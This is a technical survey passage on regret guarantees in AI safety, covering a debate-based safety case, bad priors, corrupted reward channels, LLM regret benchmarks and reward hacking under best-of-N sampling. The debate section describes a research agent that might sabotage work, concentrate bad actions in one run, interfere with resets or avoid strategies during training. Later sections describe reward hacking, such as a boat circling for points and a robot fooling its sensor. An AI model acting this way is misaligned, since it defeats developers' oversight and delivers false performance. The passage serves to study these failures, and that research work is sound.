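A learner with bandit feedback can have a regret bound that doesn't depend on the size of a possible catastrophe if it knows roughly which actions are dangerous. Before acting, it can rehearse some decisions, which reveals their reward and risk but earns nothing. It rehearses an action with a probability proportional to an overestimate of its risk. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10^20 and the learner accepts an expected loss of at most 10 per action. It then always rehearses an action with a 10^(−19) chance of catastrophe, and rehearses one with a 10^(−20) chance at least a tenth of the time. Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of rehearsals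 can be of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 for a million rounds. The proof assumes that some action is always safe and that the estimates never understate a risk, which is false if there is a danger nobody suspects. It also assumes that the estimates overstate the total number of required rehearsals by at most a constant factor.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a simulation of one judges the debate, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The sketch has four main claims:

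1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debates evaluate every action, and retraining takes place every k steps. The company uses a paper only if it passes several further debates.

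With a perfect training signal, the regret would be of order ρk√T, as in Christiano's setting. Since debates can reward wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

This bound grows linearly. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, its two terms are 10,000 and 1,000 after a million steps, and both reach 100,000 after 100 million steps. After that, the second term is larger, and the bound on average regret never falls below 0.1% per step.

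Safety therefore depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it. If a run has 10,000 actions and at most 0.1% of them are bad, the agent can take up to ten bad actions. The run is safe if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but not if it takes ten.

This calculation is valid only if the error rate holds within each run. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that behaved perfectly in the first 99 runs could take all 1,000 in the last run. Christiano's saved-up advantage is the same problem with points instead of errors. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to carry out a plan across several runs, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent could interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system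 could coordinate without communicating.

The argument has several other gaps. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Debaters may win with false arguments whose flaws neither side can find in reasonable time, and human judges may make systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

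Buhl and colleagues also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. If one action can be disastrous, Z is 1, and retraining comes too late. They suggest running debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes one. This could lower the error rate of the actions it takes, but they acknowledge that it would only partly repair the fourth claim.

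## What is the guarantee worth if every comparator is bad or the score is wrong?

A regret bound holds however bad the comparators are, so performance can collapse after training without violating the bound. Suppose a learner runs Hedge on 1,000 rules, and the best rule errs 1% of the time for 100,000 rounds. Then the inputs change, and every rule errs 60% of the time for another 100,000 rounds. Hedge's regret bound over the 200,000 rounds is 831, and Hedge can satisfy it while erring 60% of the time after the change.

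In an exchange about training AI systems with the help of other AI systems, Christiano's critic argued that a regret bound is meaningful in practice only if the comparator class contains a hypothesis that does the task well on all possible inputs. Otherwise a learner could have low regret and a good record but still do badly once the inputs changed.

Christiano replied that he doesn't expect any learner to come close to the right behaviour on all possible inputs. When he writes that a model can learn to do X, he means roughly that it competes with a set of hypotheses, one of which does X. Doing X means performing well enough on average over the tasks that actually arise. If the tasks change over time, a single hypothesis has to do well on all of them.

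Someone then has to show that the class contains such a hypothesis. Christiano agreed, and suggested two kinds of evidence. Developers can test in advance whether a system is good at simple tasks that don't get harder as systems become more capable. For other tasks, he would argue that if a system can do something with a large effect on the world, it can also handle the subtasks needed to do it safely, provided they aren't much harder. He expected this argument to stay informal. It depends mostly on the comparison of difficulty, which could fail because checking that a plan is safe may be harder than carrying it out.

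### Bayesian regret and bad priors

An agent can also be compared with the best policy for its true environment, instead of with a list of policies. No agent can match that policy in every environment, as Heaven or Hell shows, so Bayesian regret takes an average. Write w_ν for the prior weight of environment ν, V_ν(π) for the expected reward of policy π there, and V*_ν for the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve there. Then

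Bayesian regret of π = Σ w_ν (V*_ν − V_ν(π)).

Bayesian regret is a weighted sum of non-negative regrets, so the regret in any one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the Bayesian regret is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1 in an environment with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.0001, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because the regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

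Kosoy has argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She thinks this includes deep learning methods, although nobody can yet describe the right prior for them. The word "natural" is essential here. In prediction, a poor choice of universal prior costs a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it can ruin an agent like AIXI permanently. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

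1. Pick any computable policy π, however bad, and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, every later reward is 0.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the weights in the ordinary mixture by ε/2, or 0.005.

The agent is now about 99% sure that deviating from π leads to hell. It expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds evidence against this belief, because the environment with hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations for an agent that follows π. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent can keep following it and score 1/3, although guessing at random would score 1/2.

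Such a change would have little effect on a pure predictor. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so the mixture bound rises by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. The agent differs because it never observes what would have happened if it had disobeyed, whereas a predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicts.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which its Bayesian regret is as close to the minimum as we like, so requiring low Bayesian regret rules out no computable policy unless we also restrict the prior.

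Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal unless some other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies must take different actions after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The other policy does worse than π there, so π is still Pareto optimal.

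More exploration helps an agent overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior may end up trying everything, as Inq does, including actions that could destroy it. The prior does no lasting harm if every environment in the class is a Markov decision process without traps and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit.

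### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Even a good prior doesn't help when the true environment isn't in the class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that this is to be expected for agents in the physical world, because any class with an exact description of physics would be intractably large and the world's computational complexity is far beyond the agent's own. The paper's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that specify some aspects of the world and leave the rest open.

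*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because the fair prices of bets that pay $100 on red and $100 on black would add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. But if a person considers every probability of red from 30% to 70% possible and values each bet by its worst case, both bets on the second urn are worth $30, while both bets on the first are worth $50.

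In the general definition, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. The set is convex, which means that it also contains every mixture of its members. In each round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. M is true if the environment always stays within these sets. Write g_M(a) for the guaranteed reward of action a, which is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a). The learner's regret over T rounds is then

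T × (largest g_M(a) over all actions a) − (learner's expected total reward)

in the worst environment for which M is true. The learner doesn't know which hypotheses are true, so a useful bound has to hold for every M in the class.

Suppose there are two arms, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1, and two hypotheses. The first is that A's expected reward is at least 0.7 in every round, whatever happened before. It does not constrain B's rewards. The second is that B's expected reward is at least 0.6 in every round, and it does not constrain A's rewards. A simple learner plays A until its total reward is more than 215 below 0.7 times the number of rounds played, then switches permanently to B.

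- If the hypothesis about A is true, the learner switches within 10,000 rounds with a probability below 1 in 10,000, so its expected regret is less than 1.
- If only the hypothesis about B is true, the learner can fall at most about 216 behind the benchmark of 6,000 before it switches, and B earns at least the benchmark on average from then on.

An opponent could choose the rewards that a hypothesis leaves open, and these bounds would still hold.

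This learner tries hypotheses one at a time, which doesn't work when there are infinitely many. One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips. They divide these between the beach and the cinema depending on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis fixes the average total and leaves the split open. The benchmark is the best constant setting of the lights under the worst possible split.

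Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds is of order √N, up to logarithms, when the hypotheses consist of linear equations about average outcomes, as in this example. The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters and on the geometry of the hypotheses, but not on the number of actions. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, the bound falls to order log N. Inequalities are much harder to learn from than equations. In one family of hypotheses consisting of inequalities in D dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D = 21.

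Appel and Kosoy improve the √N bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of the square of that number. Their learner makes its forecasts with a prediction market, an idea partly taken from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts keep falling outside its sets. The learner chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. Since no bettor can hold more than this total, the forecasts have to become consistent with every true hypothesis.

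A forecast can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. If the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 and the arm really pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who makes money when the forecasts overestimate rewards. The learner then picks actions that either have a high forecast reward or help to distinguish between hypotheses.

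The method also works for Markov decision processes in which the environment may choose each transition from a set of distributions. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, average regret falls to 0.07 after about 100 million episodes, where the benchmark is at most 1 per episode. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same dependence on T. Each episode starts afresh, so the bound doesn't cover permanent damage.

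### What the weaker benchmark gives up

Kosoy calls this a "weaker notion of regret", because the learner only has to match what it could have guaranteed. In the example with two arms, suppose A in fact always pays 0.8 and B always pays 0.9. The learner stays with A and earns 8,000, which is 1,000 more than the benchmark but 1,000 less than B would have earned. Adding the true hypothesis that B pays at least 0.9 to the class would raise the benchmark to 9,000. The hypothesis class therefore plays the role of the comparator class, and a better hypothesis class gives a better guarantee.

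The shortfall can be larger when the other player reacts. Against Tit for Tat, a hypothesis that does not specify the opponent's next move guarantees 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a learner that always defects meets this benchmark too. Long trials help, as they do with policy regret, because an action in Appel and Kosoy's framework can be a whole policy. Cooperating for 100 moves earns at least 297, whatever happened before. A learner whose class includes this hypothesis has to earn close to that amount.

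The stronger benchmark, the best action in hindsight, is sometimes unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision problems in which regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their own benchmark avoids this, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection from Christiano's critic. If the only true hypothesis in the class rules nothing out, the guaranteed reward is 0 and the bound is vacuous. The designer still has to find a true and useful statement about part of the world, but this is much easier than describing all of it.

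### When the score is wrong

These benchmarks assume that the rewards measure what the designer wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents for which this is false in some situations. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

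Regret is computed from the score, so the circling boat becomes the comparator to match. Suppose racing properly scores 0.8 per round and is worth 0.8 to the designer, while circling scores 1 and is worth nothing. With these two policies as experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is 59. Each round of racing adds 0.2 to the regret, so Hedge races in at most about 295 rounds on average. The designer gets at most 236 units of value out of a possible 8,000, and a tighter regret bound would lower that maximum further.

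A larger comparator class can also make the problem worse when the score is wrong, because it is more likely to include a policy that exploits the fault. Hedge would have been harmless here if racing had been the only policy in the class.

Everitt and colleagues therefore compute regret from the true reward, which the agent doesn't see. They prove that without any assumption about the errors, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Every environment has a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent sees the same scores. The agent behaves identically in both, so its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per round, and it can't do well in both. In another of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum score by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't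 tell from the scores alone whether the false score is this one or the one for baking cakes.

Limiting the number of errors isn't enough by itself. Suppose there are 100 states and at most two of them have false scores. The agent can go to any state and stay there, and at least half the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that trusts the scores can still end up in a state worth 0.01 when another is worth 1. The same can happen to a Bayesian agent that knows about the possible errors and tries to maximize the true reward. Once it has seen every score, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior, and in some environment consistent with those scores, that state is one of the two with false scores. The agent can't discover the error because it sees each state's score only while it is in that state.

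Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for example from a supervisor's choices, stories, or careful human evaluations. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and sensors fail in at most one of them. If the agent receives the same report in both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, the report must be true, because a false report in both would mean the sensors had failed in both. An agent that sees a state's score only while in that state would also see 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but it couldn't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

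More generally, if sensors fail in at most q states, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states, because most of the reports are then correct. For example, five states are enough when q = 2. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, it can achieve sublinear regret on them, provided there are no traps. The proof's upper bound on the learning time is loose. It is about 20 million steps for ten states, two actions and at most five steps on average between any two states.

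This remedy works for errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those caused by a broken sensor. But if the supervisor systematically misjudges a state, every report about that state is wrong in the same way, and a majority vote gives the same wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably need different assumptions.

Their other remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among high-scoring options instead of picking the highest-scoring one. Suppose 100 states score at least 0.9, and at most five of these scores are false. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.855, while an agent that picks the highest score may get nothing. Quantilisation works only if good states greatly outnumber those with false scores, and it gives up low regret on the observed score. If the highest score is 1 and the 100 states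 average 0.95, the randomizing agent's regret grows linearly, reaching 500 after 10,000 rounds.

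## What do regret benchmarks show about language models?

Language models have no regret guarantee, but researchers can have a model play the repeated game and compare its losses with those of the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o this way. In each round, the prompt contained the past losses of all the actions, and the model answered with a probability for each action. The losses were between 0 and 10, and most loss sequences were random or followed a simple trend. The models also played repeated games against each other.

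In most of these tests, regret grew sublinearly, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms. Park and colleagues measured the growth by fitting a power of the number of rounds to the regret. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, the exponent was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. At these rates, playing ten times as many rounds multiplies regret by about seven for GPT-4o and about four for follow-the-regularized-leader.

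However, Hedge's bound holds for every sequence, and Park and colleagues couldn't rule out linear regret for GPT-4 on two simple ones. In the first, the better of two actions alternates from round to round, with some noise in the losses. (Without the noise, GPT-4 recognized the pattern and did well.) In the second, an adversary sees the model's probabilities, then assigns a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. If the model puts 90% on the likelier action every round, it loses 9 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. After 100 rounds the model's regret is at least 400, whereas Hedge's bound is 59.

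Park and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to minimize regret directly. Their training loss can give extra weight to the sequences with the highest regret. The trained networks had sublinear regret on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed. For a network with a single simplified attention layer, Park and colleagues proved that the best parameters implement follow-the-regularized-leader.

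These tests mostly measured external regret, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma two models that always defect score better than two that always cooperate. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) extend the training method to swap regret, which doesn't reward cooperation either. They show that a known low-swap-regret algorithm is a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero, so training could stop there, though it could also stop elsewhere.

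### Training on low-regret runs

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, use regret to select training data for full-sized language models.

1. The model plays the same decision problem several times and writes out its reasoning.
2. The trainer, who knows the true rewards, computes the regret of each run and keeps the runs with the lowest regret.
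3. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the text of these runs and goes back to step 1.

The training problems had three actions and 15 or 25 rounds. The table gives some results on longer runs. The standard algorithm is follow-the-regularized-leader when the model sees every reward, and UCB when it gets bandit feedback. UCB picks the action whose reward could plausibly be the highest.

| Model and rounds | Feedback | Measure | Before | After | Standard algorithm |
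|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, 50 | every reward (uniform) | average regret | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b, 50 | every reward (Gaussian) | average regret | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25 | every reward (uniform) | average regret | 22.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 | bandit | worst run | 228 | 187 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 | bandit | worst run | 173 | 144 | 227 |

The untrained models beat the standard algorithm in the first three rows, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because when rewards are independent random draws, a learner that picks the option with the best average so far can outperform an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards. In the two bandit tests, comparisons of final regret before and after training were inconclusive (p = 0.28 and 0.09).

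Selecting runs by regret can also select for luck. With bandit feedback, a run that happens to start with the best action and never tries another has zero regret, but a model that copies it doesn't learn to explore. In practice, the trained Qwen model neglected the best action less often early in the run. The accompanying proof that imitating the best runs leads to a low-regret algorithm covers only a simplified network that is given the reward for every action.

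Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on rewards that drift over time, against a comparator that takes the best action in each round. With three actions and 100 rounds, training lowered the worst regret from 428 to 370. But the share of runs in which the model never chose the best action in the last 2% of rounds rose from 18% to 22%. Actions had no lasting effects in any of the study's tasks, so the results don't cover traps.

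Other studies help explain the high regret. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that models commit to an action too early, repeat whichever action is most frequent in the history, and fail to act on their knowledge. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that most language models also explore less well than people in open-ended tasks.

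*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses regret within a single answer to measure how well the model uses each stretch of its reasoning. The comparator is the best possible policy, which nobody can compute, so training uses a substitute for the regret.

### The names of the actions

A regret bound for Hedge or UCB doesn't depend on what the actions are called. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, show that a language model's regret can depend on little else. Their task has three actions that always pay 75, 50 and 25. Regret is 0 if the model always picks the best action and 1 if it always picks the worst. In one version the model recommends clothing, and the actions have random strings as names or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which can be accurate or swapped:

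| | Accurate labels | Random strings | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo had zero regret when the labels were accurate but picked the worst action every time when they were swapped, so its zero regret is not evidence of learning. Gemini was more robust, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the labels were misleading descriptions of the clothes. Each of these figures is an average over only ten runs. A prompt warning about misleading labels usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

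The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though subtracting 100 from every reward does not change the regret of any sequence of actions.

The comparator in this study is the best action. A benchmark with natural labels can't show whether a model learns from rewards or guesses well from names, unless the designer also swaps them.

### Comparators that the base model covers

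The rewards in these experiments are correct. Developers who train a language model on human preferences have to use a learned score instead. People compare pairs of responses from a base model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to raise the predicted reward. The reward model can be badly wrong about responses that the base model rarely gives, because the data contain few or none of them.

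In this literature, regret is the difference in expected true reward between a comparator π* and the trained model, and doesn't accumulate over rounds. How small it can be depends on the coverage coefficient. Write π*(y) and π_ref(y) for the probabilities that the comparator and the base model give to response y. Then

C(π*) = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*.

Suppose the base model gives response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time. The coefficient C(π) is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for a comparator that always gives A, and 100 for one that always gives B. Suppose also that the reward model is exact on A but wrong by 0.5 on B. Its mean squared error on the base model's responses is ε² = 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε is 0.05 and the reward model looks accurate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from any policy π is at most ε√C(π).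 This bound is about 0.05 for always giving A and 0.5 for always giving B.

Suppose A is worth 0.6 and the reward model scores B at 0.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, B could be worth anything from 0.3 to 1. A learner that picks B may lose 0.3 compared with A, and one that picks A may lose 0.4 compared with B. A guarantee limited to well-covered comparators rules out the 0.3 loss but permits the 0.4 loss.

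Coverage worsens quickly as text gets longer. If a comparator chooses each word independently with a coverage coefficient of 1.05 per word, its coefficient over 1,000 words is 1.05^1000, or about 10^21. The guarantee is then too weak to be useful unless the reward model is almost perfect.

### Chi-squared regularization

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for departing from the base model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty is too weak and replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. Chi-squared grows in proportion to a response's rarity under the base model, whereas KL grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. In the example, always giving B has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 49.5. If B's base probability were one in a million, the figures would be 13.8 and about 500,000.

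If we multiply each divergence by 0.05 and subtract it from the predicted reward, the best policy under the KL penalty gives B 36% of the time, and the best policy under the chi-squared penalty gives it 5% of the time. A stronger KL penalty would solve the problem here, but in some other cases a KL penalty of any strength fails.

Huang and colleagues implement the new penalty by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on the preference data without a separate reward model. They prove that the amount of data needed to match a comparator depends on that comparator's coverage. For methods without such caution, the amount typically depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if nobody wants to match that policy. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the true rewards. They also show that a guarantee of this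 kind is impossible for more general preferences.

### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use the reward model without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. In the example it returns B whenever B appears at least once:

| N | Chance of returning B | Predicted reward | True reward if B is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
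| 1 | 1% | 0.602 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.727 | 0.410 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.800 | 0.300 |

Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while true performance falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that with realistic responses, performance typically rises before it falls, because drawing more samples also produces better answers at first.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound both effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret against a comparator with coverage coefficient C is at most

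C/N + ε√N,

provided that N is at least about C. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and the second is the risk of picking one with an inflated score. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the best N is about 3,400, where the two terms add up to about 0.088. At N = 1,000,000 the second term is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret really does grow as ε√N.

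They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about ε√C, which is 0.01 in this example. Best-of-N comes close to this limit if N is well chosen and the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is never much larger than its average, C. The ratio meets this condition in some tasks where answers are either right or wrong. For example, if the base model is right 5% of the time, a comparator that gives only the base model's right answers, in the same proportions, has a ratio of 20 for each of them. In general, the largest ratio can be far above the average, and then no choice of N may bring best-of-N close to the limit.

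Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty while sampling. It uses N responses to calculate a threshold, then draws more and accepts each with a probability that rises with its score above the threshold. With the right penalty strength, regret is of order ε√C, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the example this takes about 10,000 samples.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions. With the small model Phi-3-Mini, N = 8,192 and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison favours the new method because Huang and colleagues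 tuned its penalty strength but kept N fixed.

### What this implies for reward hacking

A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail when it is used to pick one answer from many, because only the top scores matter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Half of the right answers score above 1, compared with 31% of the wrong ones. But only 0.003% of the right answers score above 5, compared with 0.6% of the wrong ones, so best-of-N sampling mostly selects wrong answers when N, the number of answers sampled, is large enough.

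The same problem occurs in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that selection increasingly favours actions with inflated scores as the number of candidates grows. With 75 candidates, choosing at random with a preference for high scores helped only modestly compared with always taking the top-scoring action.

Best-of-N can't return anything the base model would never produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under the base model and the number of draws. If one response in a million exploits the reward model, best-of-100 draws such a response on about 0.01% of prompts, or about 10,000 times over 100 million prompts.

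Limiting the number of draws also limits what the system can achieve, even if the responses are scored perfectly. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N can match a comparator if the base model covers most of the comparator's responses well enough, and that for any poorly covered comparator, best-of-N fails on some reward function. A developer who wants answers far better than the base model's usual ones therefore has to improve the base model or collect new feedback on rarer responses.

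Good coverage doesn't help with errors that the human judges make, such as overrating flattery. The reward model learns these errors, so ε, its distance from the true reward, can be large even when the model predicts the judges' choices accurately.
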